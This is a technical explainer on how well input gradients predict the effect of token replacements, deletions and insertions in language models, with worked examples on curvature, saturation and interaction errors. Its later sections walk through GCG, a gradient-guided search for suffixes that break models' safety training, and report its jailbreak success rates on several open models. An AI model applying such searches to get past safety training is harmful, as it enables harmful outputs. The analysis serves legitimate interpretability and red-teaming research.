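# How well gradients predict the effect of changing tokens in a language model

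## What a gradient says about a token edit

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time from the tokens before it. Tokens are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. The sure way to find out what a different token in a prompt would have done is to make the change and run the model again. But with a vocabulary of a hundred thousand tokens and a prompt of ordinary length, trying every single-token change takes millions of runs. The calculus used to train neural networks also gives a gradient at the input, and one multiplication turns that gradient into a predicted effect for every possible replacement at once. Researchers use these predictions to explain outputs and to search for prompts that make a model misbehave. The predictions can be badly wrong, because they treat a jump from one token to another as if it were a very small step.

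### How a discrete text comes to have a gradient

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the transformer the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer computes with numbers, so it first looks up each token in a table with one row per vocabulary entry. The row is the token's embedding, a vector (list) of hundreds or thousands of numbers set by training. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, the table has about 248,320 rows of 1,024 numbers each, according to the tutorial *Chapter 3 · Embeddings*. That is about 254 million numbers, or about 30% of the model.

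Everything after the lookup is smooth arithmetic on real numbers, ending in the loss, a single number that measures how far the output is from some target. In training, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. An investigator can use another quantity instead, such as the log-probability of one particular answer. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each number that went in. Each slope is how fast the loss would change if that number changed slightly and the others stayed fixed. A forward pass computes the loss, and a backward pass uses the chain rule to compute all the slopes together. Training needs the slopes for the model's weights, but the same backward pass can also compute them for the embeddings.

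A language model looks up each token's vector in an embedding table, but the layers above the lookup can compute a loss for any vector, whether or not it is in the table. The loss is therefore a function on a continuous space, even though no token lies a hundredth of the way from "warm" to "cold". The tokens are isolated points in that space, and the gradient is the slope of the loss at one of them.

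The embedding lookup can also be included in the gradient calculation if it is written as a multiplication. A one-hot vector has a 1 for the chosen token and a 0 for every other vocabulary item. Multiplying it by the embedding table gives that token's row, which, as Sebastian Raschka explains, is the same result as the lookup. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) points out that this matters because the multiplication is differentiable, whereas fetching a row by its index is not.

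### The estimate for a replacement

Write $L$ for the loss, $e_{\text{old}}$ for the embedding of the token now at position $i$, and $g_i$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector at that position. Replacing the token moves the vector from $e_{\text{old}}$ to $e_{\text{new}}$ while the rest of the text stays fixed. The exact effect of the edit is $L(e_{\text{new}}) - L(e_{\text{old}})$. Taylor's theorem expands the loss around the old token:

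$$L(e_{\text{new}}) = L(e_{\text{old}}) + (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}})\cdot g_i + \text{terms in higher powers of the displacement}$$

Drop the higher terms and the first-order estimate is left:

$$\Delta L \approx (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}})\cdot g_i$$

The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. A negative result predicts that the edit will lower the loss. The estimate would be exact if the loss were a linear function of the embedding. In a real model it isn't, and the error in the estimate comes from curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes along the path of the edit.

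The formula can be evaluated without running the model on the new token. One backward pass gives $g_i$ for every position, the embedding table is already in memory, and the rest is multiplication. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) used the formula to test translation systems in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*. They note that scoring every word at every position is a single matrix product, which takes no more compute than the step in which the model computes its output scores over the vocabulary.

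Llama-3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so a stretch of 20 tokens allows about 2.6 million single replacements. Estimating all their effects with the gradient takes one forward pass, one backward pass and a matrix product, while computing them exactly takes 2.6 million forward passes. *Functional Homotopy* (Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2024) checked the estimate against exact effects on a sample, trying every token in the vocabulary at four positions in each of 20 prompts. For Llama-3 alone, that is about ten million substitutions.

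*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced the formula to text. It targeted a classifier that read news stories character by character, and its basic edit, a "flip", replaced one character with another. The paper represented a flip as a vector in one-hot space, with −1 at the old character, +1 at the new one and zeros elsewhere, and took the slope of the loss in that direction. It also tried the method on whole words in film reviews, where strict rules for preserving meaning left only 41 altered sentences.

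HotFlip takes the gradient with respect to the one-hot vector, whereas Michel and colleagues take it with respect to the embedding. For ranking replacements the choice makes no difference. The embedding is the one-hot vector times the table, so by the chain rule the one-hot gradient has, at the entry for token $w$, the number $e_w \cdot g_i$. (*Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) has the same step for the entry of the word already in place.) HotFlip's flip vector subtracts the old token's entry from the new token's:

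$$e_{\text{new}}\cdot g_i - e_{\text{old}}\cdot g_i = (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}})\cdot g_i$$

So the two versions agree number for number, and therefore in ranking.

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020), a search for prompts that draw knowledge out of a model, improves on HotFlip by running the model on the $k$ replacements with the best estimates and choosing among them by their exact effects. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a search for tokens that a model cannot reliably repeat, lists the move from one-hot to embedding gradients among AutoPrompt's improvements, but that move is not a real improvement. AutoPrompt also leaves the old token's term out of its estimates. This doesn't change the ranking at a single position, because every candidate there shares the term, but a search that compares candidates across positions must include it.

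Changing the gradient before the multiplication does alter the ranking. Michel and colleagues replaced each entry of the gradient with its sign and found that this helped their search, but the resulting score is no longer the first-order estimate.

### A worked example

Suppose the prompt is "The soup was warm", each embedding has only two numbers, and the loss is $x^2 - y + 3$, where $(x, y)$ is the last token's embedding. A real model's loss is more complicated, but with this one we can calculate the exact effect of a token edit by hand. The embedding of "warm" is (1, 0), where the loss is 4 and the gradient is (2, −1).

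| Token | Embedding | Embedding · gradient | First-order estimate | Exact effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| warm (in place) | (1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| hot | (1, 1) | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| cold | (0, 1) | −1 | −3 | −2 |
| blue | (−2, 0) | −4 | −6 | +3 |

For "cold", the displacement is (−1, 1), so the estimate is (−1 × 2) + (1 × −1) = −3. The middle column is the one-hot gradient, and subtracting the entry for "warm", which is 2, from each entry gives the column of estimates. The estimate for "hot" is exact, and the one for "cold" is 1.5 times the actual change. The formula predicts the largest improvement for "blue", the most distant candidate, but the loss increases.

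### Deletion and insertion

Deleting a token leaves no new embedding to move to, but the exact effect is still easy to define. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) remove a word, run the model on the shortened sentence and record how much its confidence falls. This takes one run per word. To estimate the effects for all words at once, they multiply each word's embedding by its gradient. This is the replacement formula with the zero vector as the new embedding and the sign reversed, so that an important word gets a positive score. The product is slightly older than HotFlip, as they cite two uses of it from 2016.

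The baseline does not have to be zero. For any baseline vector $b$, the estimated effect of a deletion is $(b - e_{\text{old}})\cdot g_i$, so the estimate depends on the baseline. In the soup example, the estimated change in loss from deleting "warm" is −2 if the baseline is zero and −2.5 if it is the average of the four embeddings in the table.

Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, found that the choice of baseline affected how well a trained model performed. They started from a reward model that scores each step of a worked solution, used the deletion estimate to divide each step's score among its tokens, and trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on the result. The trained model averaged 53.8% on seven benchmarks with the padding token as baseline, 52.5% with the mean embedding, 51.4% with the zero vector, and 50.3%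 with the token that marks the end of a turn. Giving every token its step's score, with no deletion estimate, produced 50.6%, slightly more than the end-of-turn baseline. They plausibly attribute that baseline's low result to the end-of-turn token's bearing on whether an answer is complete. The reward model's score depends partly on completeness, so inserting the token adds a signal where the aim was to remove one. These accuracies were measured after training and do not show how close any of the estimates came to the exact effect.

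None of these baselines reproduces a real deletion, which shortens the text and moves every later token one place to the left. Ebrahimi and colleagues accounted for this shift by treating a deletion as a series of flips, replacing each character with the one to its right, and adding up the estimates. In their classifier, the series stopped at the end of the word. In a language model, it would continue to the end of the text, and every flip would add its own error to the sum.

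Insertion has no natural formula because, before the edit, the new position has no vector, and so no gradient to multiply or old embedding to subtract. Ebrahimi and colleagues made room for a new character by shifting the later ones to the right, into an empty slot at the end of the word. Another approach is to insert a placeholder, run the model, and then treat the edit as a replacement. Shin and colleagues in effect do this, since the tokens they add to a prompt all start out as mask tokens. But the gradient is then computed on the text with the placeholder in it, so it depends on which placeholder is used. Cardoso and colleagues avoid the problem by drawing the tokens their search inserts from the model's next-token predictions, without using the gradient.

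Any edit can also change how the text splits into tokens, as Michel and colleagues note. A replacement that looks like a swap of one token for another may then reach the model as a different sequence, in which case the gradient estimate applies to an edit that never took place.

### Four meanings of "reliable"

Did the estimate do well on the soup? That depends on the question.

- Right sign: the estimate correctly predicts whether the loss rises or falls. It did so for two candidates of the three.
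- Right size: the predicted change is close to the exact effect. This held for "hot", roughly for "cold", and not at all for "blue".
- Right ranking: the candidates come out in their true order. The estimate put "blue" first, then "cold", then "hot", when the true order is "cold", "hot", "blue". It got one pair of the three the right way round.
- Best edits in the shortlist: the truly best replacements are somewhere among the top few by estimate. Anyone who ran the model on the top two would have found "cold", the best edit available, and "blue" would have cost them one wasted run.

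Experiments measure different items on this list, and success on one does not imply success on the others. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) tests how well the gradient predicts the size of an effect. The experimenters scaled down a token's internal state at one layer of a small Qwen model, on eight chains of reasoning about school mathematics, and compared the drop in the answer's log-likelihood with the first-order prediction. The median result came within about 10% of the prediction. That is good for shrinking a vector towards zero in places chosen for their large effect, but it does not show how well the formula would rank a hundred thousand replacement words. Feng and colleagues report that their estimate chose the same words for removal as an exhaustive search, but this shows agreement only about the least important word, at the bottom of the ranking. Wang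 and colleagues compare whole rankings, with extra weight on the top. Cardoso and colleagues test both whether well-ranked tokens bring large improvements and whether the tokens that bring large improvements were well ranked.

How accurate the estimate needs to be depends largely on whether anyone checks it by running the model on the edited text. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), a search for prompts that break a model's safety training, uses the estimate to draw up a shortlist and the exact effect to choose from it, so it can tolerate a poor ranking. AutoPrompt does the same, as does the search by Cardoso and colleagues for text that strongly activates a chosen direction inside a model. Saliency scores, which mark how much each input token matters, are usually reported without this check, and the token rewards that Wu, Tan and colleagues use in training usually go unchecked too. Attribution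 patching applies the same approximation to a model's internal components, to find out which of them respond to an edit. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes a variant for training data, which estimates how replacing one token in a training text would change the test loss of a model that learns from it. That variant makes the replacement with the highest estimate without first checking the exact effects of a shortlist.

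## Why the estimate goes wrong

Taylor's theorem gives both the first-order estimate and a formula for its error. In a transformer, that error can be large because the new token is far from the old one, because the output has levelled off, or because several changes act together.

### The remainder

Write $\delta$ for the displacement $e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}$, and imagine moving the vector in a straight line from the old embedding to the new one while $t$ goes from 0 to 1. The exact effect depends on the slope at every point of that line. The estimate uses only the slope at the start, and Taylor's theorem adds the missing part as a remainder:

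$$L(e_{\text{new}}) = L(e_{\text{old}}) + \delta\cdot g_i + \int_0^1 (1-t)\,\delta^{\top}H(e_{\text{old}}+t\delta)\,\delta\;dt$$

$H$ is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that records how fast each slope changes as each number in the embedding changes. The product $\delta^{\top}H\delta$ is the curvature in the direction of the edit. Bends near the start of the path get the most weight, through the factor $1-t$, because an early bend alters the slope for the whole of the remaining distance. (Averaging the slope along the line, as the saliency method integrated gradients does, removes the error but takes many more runs.)

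If the curvature is constant, the integral is $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}H\delta$. The soup loss, $x^2 - y + 3$, curves only in the $x$ direction, with a second derivative of 2, so the remainder is the square of the horizontal distance. That distance is 0 for "hot", 1 for "cold" and 3 for "blue", so the three estimates were off by 0, 1 and 9.

In a real model the curvature changes along the step. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, study the same approximation for a model's internal components. They split the remainder into $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}H\delta$, with $H$ taken at the starting point, and a leftover no larger than $L_3\lVert\delta\rVert^3/6$. Here $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is the length of the step and $L_3$ is a cap on how fast the Hessian changes per unit of distance. They compute the first part and use it to correct attribution patching. The cap is harder to find.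 They estimate it from three points on each path, which can only underestimate it, and the resulting bound holds in 82% of cases in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B.

### Distance

Take a loss of $-x + 0.3x^2$ and start at $x = 0$, where the slope is −1.

| Step | First-order estimate | Exact effect | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.097 | 0.003 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| 2 | −2 | −0.8 | 1.2 |
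| 4 | −4 | +0.8 | 4.8 |

If the only available tokens are at 1, 2 and 4, the gradient method ranks the one at 4 first, although choosing it increases the loss. The loss stops falling at about 1.7 and is back at its starting value by 3.3, but the slope at zero doesn't determine either point. Wang and colleagues prove that the token GCG ranks first is the best possible choice if the loss is linear, so bad choices come from treating the loss as linear.

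The step from one token's embedding to another's is usually long relative to the embeddings themselves, because most embeddings point in very different directions. *LLaCO* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured these directions in eight language models while designing a text generator that works in embedding space. For each model, it compared 4,096 tokens with the whole vocabulary, excluding special tokens, using the cosine, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The average cosine between tokens was 0.016 to 0.030, depending on the model, so most tokens are nearly at right angles to each other. Even the nearest token had an average cosine of only 0.23 to 0.49.

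The cosine between two embeddings doesn't depend on their lengths, but it still limits how close they can be. If the angle between the old and new embeddings is $\theta$, the distance between them is at least $\sin\theta$ times the old one's length, regardless of the new one's length. The last column of the table applies this bound to three of the models.

| Model | Cosine, average pair | Cosine, nearest token | Shortest possible step, as a share of the old embedding's length |
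|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.017 | 0.23 | 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.016 | 0.34 | 94% |
| Moonlight-16B | 0.023 | 0.49 | 87% |

In these models, swapping a typical token for its closest neighbour moves the embedding almost as far as setting it to zero, which would move it by 100% of its length. An average swap between embeddings of equal length moves it by about 140%.

Some tokens have closer neighbours. In Llama-3.1-8B, one token in a hundred has a neighbour with a cosine of 0.68 or more, which lowers the floor to about 73%. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) notes that pairs such as "hi" with and without a leading space often lie close together, but that only a small fraction of swaps are this harmless. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) plots distances between vocabulary vectors in five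 models, and in Llama and OLMo the distances range down to zero. The few near-duplicates are of little use to a search, because swapping one for the other changes almost nothing.

Wang and colleagues note that attacks on image classifiers, by contrast, stay within a small continuous region around the original picture, where a linear approximation is precise. A change of two brightness levels out of 255 moves a pixel by less than 1% of its range. The attack combines a great many such changes, each in the direction of its own slope. If the approximation is still too rough, the attacker can make every change ten times smaller, compute a new gradient and repeat. A token swap makes one large change at one position and can't be divided into smaller steps. If this explanation is right, gradients should rank changes much better for images than for text, which Wang and colleagues also measured.

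A language model can process points between token embeddings. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) fed models mixtures of two token embeddings. When asked to repeat a mixture of "apples" and "bananas", a model did not favour any token unrelated to the two fruits. The model treated a mixture of "cats" and "dogs" as an animal, but whether it treated the animal as one that meows depended on the proportions. Text can contain only actual tokens, however, so a method that follows the gradient in small steps through this space must eventually jump to one, and that jump brings back the distance error.

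### Saturation and the choice of output measure

Suppose a model gives an answer a probability $p$ of 0.953. The log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, are then 3. An edit that lowers the log-odds to −3 cuts the probability to 0.047, a change of −0.905. But the probability curve is almost flat near certainty, and its slope at the starting point, $p(1-p)$, is only 0.045. Multiplying this slope by the change of −6 in log-odds gives an estimate of −0.271, less than a third of the real change.

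In log-odds, the estimate for this edit is exact. The log-probability, which is the usual basis for a loss, behaves differently again:

| Output measure | From 3 to −3: estimate | From 3 to −3: exact | From −3 to 3: estimate | From −3 to 3: exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | −0.271 | −0.905 | +0.271 | +0.905 |
| Log-probability | −0.285 | −3 | +5.715 | +3 |
| Log-odds | −6 | −6 | +6 | +6 |

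When the effect is measured in log-probability, the size of the error depends on where the edit starts on the curve. Explanations of a confident answer start on the flat part, where the gradient's estimate is a tenth of the true effect. When someone searches for a prompt to make an unlikely answer likely, the edit starts on the steep part, and the estimate is nearly double the true effect.

For a single answer token and a single prompt, switching from log-odds to probability does not change the ranking of candidate tokens. The switch multiplies every estimate by the same positive number, and it leaves the true order unchanged because a higher log-odds always means a higher probability. The measure matters when someone reads the estimate as the size of the effect, or compares or averages estimates across prompts with different starting probabilities. It also matters when the target is a phrase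 of several tokens. Each token's log-probability then has its own slope, so tokens the model already expects contribute little to the summed estimate, even when an edit would make them unlikely.

A pass-or-fail measure is worse than any of these. Chen and colleagues added random noise to models' weights and scored the answers as right or wrong. The scores formed plateaus, staying the same until the noise reached a certain size, while likelihood-based scores changed smoothly. A right-or-wrong score behaves the same way when the text is edited instead of the weights. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the estimate would predict that no edit has any effect. Researchers therefore differentiate a smooth stand-in, such as the log-probability of a particular answer, but even a perfect estimate of the stand-in can miss a change in the behaviour.

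Using log-odds removes the flattening only in the last step of the calculation. The same curve appears inside the model in attention, which a transformer uses to move information between positions. For each position, the model computes a score for every position it may read from. Softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of vectors called values. If only one position's score changes, its weight $s$ follows the same S-shaped curve as the probability above, with slope $s(1-s)$. As *Self-Adjust Softmax* (2025) points out, this slope approaches 0 as the weight approaches 0 or 1.

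If a token gets 1% of the attention and its replacement would get 90%, the attention score must rise by about 6.8. The slope at 1% is 0.0099, so the estimated gain in attention weight is 0.07, while the real gain is 0.89. A token that the model ignores has almost no gradient through its attention score, even if the right replacement would dominate the output.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, observed this levelling-off in whole models. They took two prompts that differed only in the last token and recorded the model's internal state at that token after the first layer. They then replaced the first prompt's state with mixtures of the two, in 50 steps, and measured how far the output moved. When the last tokens were "mist" and "dust", the output changed at a nearly steady rate. When they were "very" and "in", in a sentence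 about a house, the output barely moved, then jumped, then barely moved again, so a gradient taken on the first flat stretch predicts that the swap hardly matters.

The difference between the two prompts' top answers, measured in logits (the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities), followed the same flat-jump-flat pattern, so using log-odds would not have removed the jump. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps were steeper in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, and grew steeper during training. Models with random weights gave almost straight lines. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, though not in Gemma. Their path starts after the first layer, so it leaves out any curvature that layer adds to a token edit.

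### Interaction

Suppose the score is $a\cdot b$, with $a = b = -1$, so the score is 1. Deleting a factor means setting it to zero, so deleting either factor or both lowers the score by 1. The slope with respect to each factor is −1 and each deletion changes the factor by +1, so the estimated effect of each deletion is −1. These estimates are exactly right for the individual deletions, but their sum, −2, is twice the actual effect of deleting both factors.

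The estimate leaves out a cross-term in the Hessian. The function has no curvature in either factor alone, but its slope with respect to $a$ depends on $b$. The cross-term adds 1 to the first-order estimate of −2, which gives the actual change of −1. Adding up the scores of several tokens ignores these cross-terms, and so does making several high-ranking swaps at once.

A single edit can interact with itself, because a transformer uses the same vector in more than one place. An attention score is the product of a query, computed from the attending position, and a key, computed from the position it attends to. When a position attends to itself, both come from the same vector. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, give an example that uses single numbers in place of vectors. An input of 3 produces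 a query of 4 × 3 = 12 and a key of 5 × 3 = 15, so the score is 180. Setting the input to zero lowers the score by 180, but the first-order estimate of the drop is 360. The estimate counts the 180 twice, once through the query with the key held fixed and once through the key with the query held fixed.

Softmax can cause the opposite error. Suppose a position gives attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. If we knock out the first score, softmax shifts all the weight to the second position, which has the same value, and the output stays at 1. Knocking out the second score alone also changes nothing. Knocking out both sends the weight to the third position, and the output drops to 0. The gradient for score $a_j$ shows why the estimates miss this:

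$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j\sum_{k\neq j}s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

Here $z$ is the output and $g_k$ is its slope with respect to the weight on position $k$. If all the positions with substantial weight contribute equally, the differences cancel and the gradient is zero. Each estimate correctly predicts that its own knockout will have no effect, but their sum incorrectly predicts that knocking out both will have no effect.

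Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. They found it in every input they tested, on average between 65 and 1,200 times per input across models and datasets, although these counts depend on cut-offs they chose for convenience. When they knocked out the two largest scores together, the effect was consistently greater than the sum of the separate effects. As a result, when a prompt states a fact twice, the tokens in both places can look unimportant.

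Normalisation layers rescale a vector to a standard size before the next calculation, so changing one number in the vector can change all the rescaled numbers. Suppose one component of the model contributes 3 in one direction and another contributes 4 in a perpendicular direction. Dividing by the vector's length, 5, gives 0.6 and 0.8. Removing the first contribution leaves (0, 4), which rescales to (0, 1). The first value therefore falls by 0.6 and the second rises by 0.2, even though the second component's contribution hasn't changed. The gradient at the original vector predicts a fall of 0.38 and a rise of 0.29.

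Rescaling also distorts the deletion estimate that uses the zero vector as its baseline. Halving an embedding leaves its normalised version unchanged. In a model such as Llama, whose first attention layer reads only the normalised embedding, shrinking a token's embedding therefore has almost no effect on that layer until the embedding is nearly zero. As a result, the part of the estimate that passes through this layer is close to zero, however much the layer depends on the token.

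Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of a neuron's own activation function is a poor guide to the size of the estimate's error. The curvature of the final output was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Most of the error came from how the rest of the network responded. In GPT-2, the Hessian also varied most along paths that started in the first layer, and the median variation fell from 0.065 for those paths to 0.0001 for paths that started in the last layer. Gemma-2-2B showed no such trend. A token edit enters before the first layer, so every layer can add to the error in its estimated effect.

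A model can have an exact linear description at one input and still be hard to predict at another. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) reconstructed the outputs of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 by multiplying the input embeddings by a matrix of slopes. The ordinary slopes did not reproduce the outputs, but slopes computed with the gradient blocked at chosen points inside the network matched them to about one part in a million. That matrix applies only to the input it was computed for, so replacing a token requires computing a new one.

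### Which errors shrink with a smaller step

All three errors in the worked examples shrink when the step is smaller. If the log-odds move from 3 to 2.9 instead of to −3, the estimated change in probability is within 5% of the exact change. If $a$ and $b$ each move only a tenth of the way to zero, their product changes by −0.19, and the summed estimate is −0.2. If the curvature is roughly constant, halving a step divides the error by four and the estimate by two, so the error halves as a share of the estimate.

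Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, varied the step size in pretrained models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. They damaged prompts by deleting, replacing or misspelling words, or by adding irrelevant sentences. Then they moved the internal state at the last position from its value for the clean prompt towards its value for the damaged one. A quarter of the way along, the first-order prediction closely matched the change in the answer's logit. At the full distance, it often failed. In the final layer, the full-distance errors were six to eight times larger when the damage had made the model's answer wrong than when the answer had stayed correct.

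Across all the measurements, errors in the failed cases were about twice as large as in the others at a quarter of the distance and about four times as large at the full distance. Garg and Beck attribute the growing gap to curvature. The curvature must change along the path, because constant curvature would make both errors grow sixteenfold between those distances and leave the ratio at two. A correction based only on the starting point would therefore miss part of the effect.

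A token swap can't take a step smaller than the distance to the nearest useful token. Wu and colleagues, who built the GlitchMiner search, blame distant tokens for the inaccuracy of earlier methods, so they apply the estimate only to the 32 nearest tokens and then compute exact values for the eight that score best. Measurements by Jia and colleagues suggest that the benefit is limited. In Llama-3.1-8B, a token has on average about nine others with a cosine similarity to it above 0.2 or below -0.2, so most of the 32 must be almost at right angles to it. For those, the step is still at least 98% of the old embedding's length, compared with 140% for an average swap. The shorter step would at best halve an error that grows with the square of the distance, and the search excludes nearly the whole vocabulary to achieve this.

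The error from interactions between separate edits is easier to avoid. Making one edit at a time and recomputing the gradient after each removes this error, though the error in estimating each individual edit remains. In the product above, the gradient recomputed after deleting $a$ correctly predicts that deleting $b$ will have no further effect.

Some errors don't depend on step size. They can arise when an edit moves later tokens or changes how the text splits into tokens. Chen and colleagues leave edits that greatly change the tokenisation out of their robustness analysis. Such errors also arise when the gradient is computed for a smooth stand-in that doesn't match the behaviour of interest.

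Training can reduce the curvature even when the step cannot be made smaller. Garg and Beck trained a small model on number sequences, then trained it further on sequences with half their entries damaged. After the further training, its first-order errors were smaller relative to the size of the step, and it answered half the questions correctly with 90% of the entries damaged, compared with 40% before.

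## Does the gradient rank replacement tokens correctly?

The gradient mostly fails to rank replacement tokens correctly over a whole vocabulary. On four language models, Wang and colleagues found that the gradient's ranking was barely closer to the true ranking than a random shuffle. But on two of those models, a search guided by the gradient succeeded clearly more often than one that picked tokens at random. These results are compatible because guiding a search takes much less than a correct ranking.

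### How GCG uses the ranking

Zou and colleagues introduced GCG in 2023. It looks for a short run of tokens to add to a request that the model would otherwise refuse. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to a chosen opening for a compliant answer. *AttnGCG* (2024) and *Talking Nonsense* (2024) both write the procedure out. Each round goes as follows:

1. Run the model forward and backward once on the current text, which gives a first-order estimate for every vocabulary token at every editable position.
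2. At each position, shortlist the $k$ tokens with the best estimates.
3. Draw a batch of single replacements at random from the shortlists.
4. Run the model on each of these edited texts to get its exact loss.
5. Keep the edit with the lowest exact loss, and start again with a new gradient.

*Talking Nonsense* used 20 editable tokens and ran the search for 1,000 rounds. With a vocabulary of 32,000, each round had 640,000 possible single replacements. The search used the gradient to shortlist 256 replacements for each token, 5,120 in total, then tested a batch of 256 on the model, about one in twenty of those shortlisted.

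Because the draw is random, the token ranked 256th at a position is as likely to be tried as the token ranked first. GCG therefore uses the ranking only to choose the shortlist, and the order of tokens within it, or among the 31,744 tokens outside it, makes no difference. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) relies on this when it replaces the gradient with a prediction of it that takes less compute, since the prediction only has to get enough useful tokens into the shortlist.

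AutoPrompt works on one position at a time and runs the model on every shortlisted token instead of a random sample. *White-to-Black* (2019) had earlier used a two-stage search to find character changes that would get a toxic sentence past a classifier. The paper notes that HotFlip's estimate "is not guaranteed to be correct", so its search used the gradient only to discard unpromising changes and ran the classifier on many of the rest, which made the search slower.

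GCG implementations also have to handle edits that change how the text splits into tokens. The implementation in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) converts each candidate to text and back to tokens, and discards it if the tokens change, unless that would leave no candidates.

### The exhaustive test

Wang and colleagues took 20 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, and tried every token in the vocabulary at four random positions in the text added to each request. They ranked the tokens at each position by exact loss, which gave 80 true rankings per model, and compared these with the gradient's rankings and with random ones.

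| Model | Vocabulary | Gradient order | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 128,256 | 0.517 | 0.50 |
| Llama-2 7B | 32,000 | 0.506 | 0.50 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,000 | 0.503 | 0.498 |
| Vicuna 7B | 32,000 | 0.507 | 0.50 |

The scores are rank-biased overlap (RBO), which is 1 for identical rankings. To compute it, take the top $d$ tokens of each list and find the share $A_d$ that they have in common. Do this for every depth $d$, then take a weighted average:

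$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d\ge 1} p^{\,d-1}A_d$$

The parameter $p$, between 0 and 1, is the probability that a reader going down both lists continues past each depth. A low $p$ puts nearly all the weight on the first few places. As $p$ approaches 1, the score for a finite list (with the weights rescaled to add up to 1) approaches a plain average over all depths.

In the soup example, the true order was "cold", "hot", "blue" and the estimated order was "blue", "cold", "hot". The two orders have different first tokens, share one of their top two, and share all of their top three. The plain average of these overlaps is (0 + 0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.5. A random order of three tokens would score 0.67 on average, so the estimate did worse than chance.

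### What the scores imply about the shortlist

Wang and colleagues do not give their value of $p$, but we can infer it from the random scores. (This inference and the calculations below are ours.) Two random orders of $n$ tokens share $d/n$ of their top $d$ on average, so if every depth has equal weight, the average overlap is $(n+1)/2n$, or almost exactly 0.5 for a long list. A smaller $p$ gives a much lower score. *Rank Biased Overlap (RBO)*, from the search toolkit PyTerrier, gives a default of 0.99, at which a random order of 32,000 tokens would score about 0.003. The published 0.50 therefore means that every depth had equal or nearly equal weight.

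With equal weights, the first 256 depths supply 0.8% of the total weight on a list of 32,000, and 0.2% on Llama-3's longer list. With $p = 0.99$ they would supply 92%. Tokens near the top still count for somewhat more than the others, because a token that is high on both lists adds to the overlap at every later depth. But even a very good shortlist would barely raise the score:

| Hypothetical ranking of 32,000 tokens | Expected score |
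|---|---|
| All tokens in random order | 0.500 |
| Best 10 in perfect order, the rest random | 0.502 |
| 51 of the best 256 on a shortlist of 256, otherwise random | 0.506 |
| Best 256 in perfect order, the rest random | 0.535 |

We would expect Llama-2's score of 0.506 if the shortlist contained 51 of the best 256 tokens. Such a shortlist would be valuable, since chance would supply only two. But a weak correlation in the middle of the ranking could produce the same score with nothing useful at the top. On Llama-3, a ranking with a perfect top 256 and everything else shuffled would score only 0.511, below the gradient's actual 0.517.

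The test shows that the gradient fails to order the vocabulary as a whole. It doesn't show how good the gradient's shortlist is, which is what GCG depends on. Wang and colleagues could find out from the losses they recorded by counting how many of the tokens with the lowest losses were in the gradient's top 256.

### The comparison with images

Wang and colleagues contrast their results with image models, for which they give a typical score above 0.90. That figure comes from *Rethinking Diversity in Deep Neural Network Testing* (2023), an earlier study with the same first author, Zi Wang. It ranked only 28 changes to each picture, by how much they would push a classifier towards a mistake. The study's baselines are 0.518 for a random order and 0.324 for a reversed one, exactly what the equal-weight formula gives for 28 items.

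On the two image classifiers shown in the main results, the gradient's ranking of small random distortions scored 0.92 to 0.95 against the true ranking. The study also tested larger changes that leave a picture recognisable, such as rotating, zooming and blurring it. These moved the pixels about 80 to 100 times as far, and the scores fell to between 0.55 and 0.57, not much above chance. Gradients therefore rank large changes to images poorly too, which supports the explanation that distance causes much of the error in ranking tokens.

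### The same gradient in a search

For the search experiment, Wang and colleagues used 200 harmful requests, half from AdvBench and half from HarmBench. They compared GCG with an otherwise identical search that drew replacement tokens at random from the whole vocabulary. A separate model judged whether each attack succeeded.

| Model | Random, 500 steps | Gradient, 500 steps | Random, 1,000 steps | Gradient, 1,000 steps |
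|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 33.5% | 44.5% | 47.0% | 59.0% |
| Llama-2 7B | 28.0% | 53.5% | 37.5% | 63.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 98.5% | 99.5% | not run | not run |
| Vicuna 7B | 99.5% | 99.5% | not run | not run |

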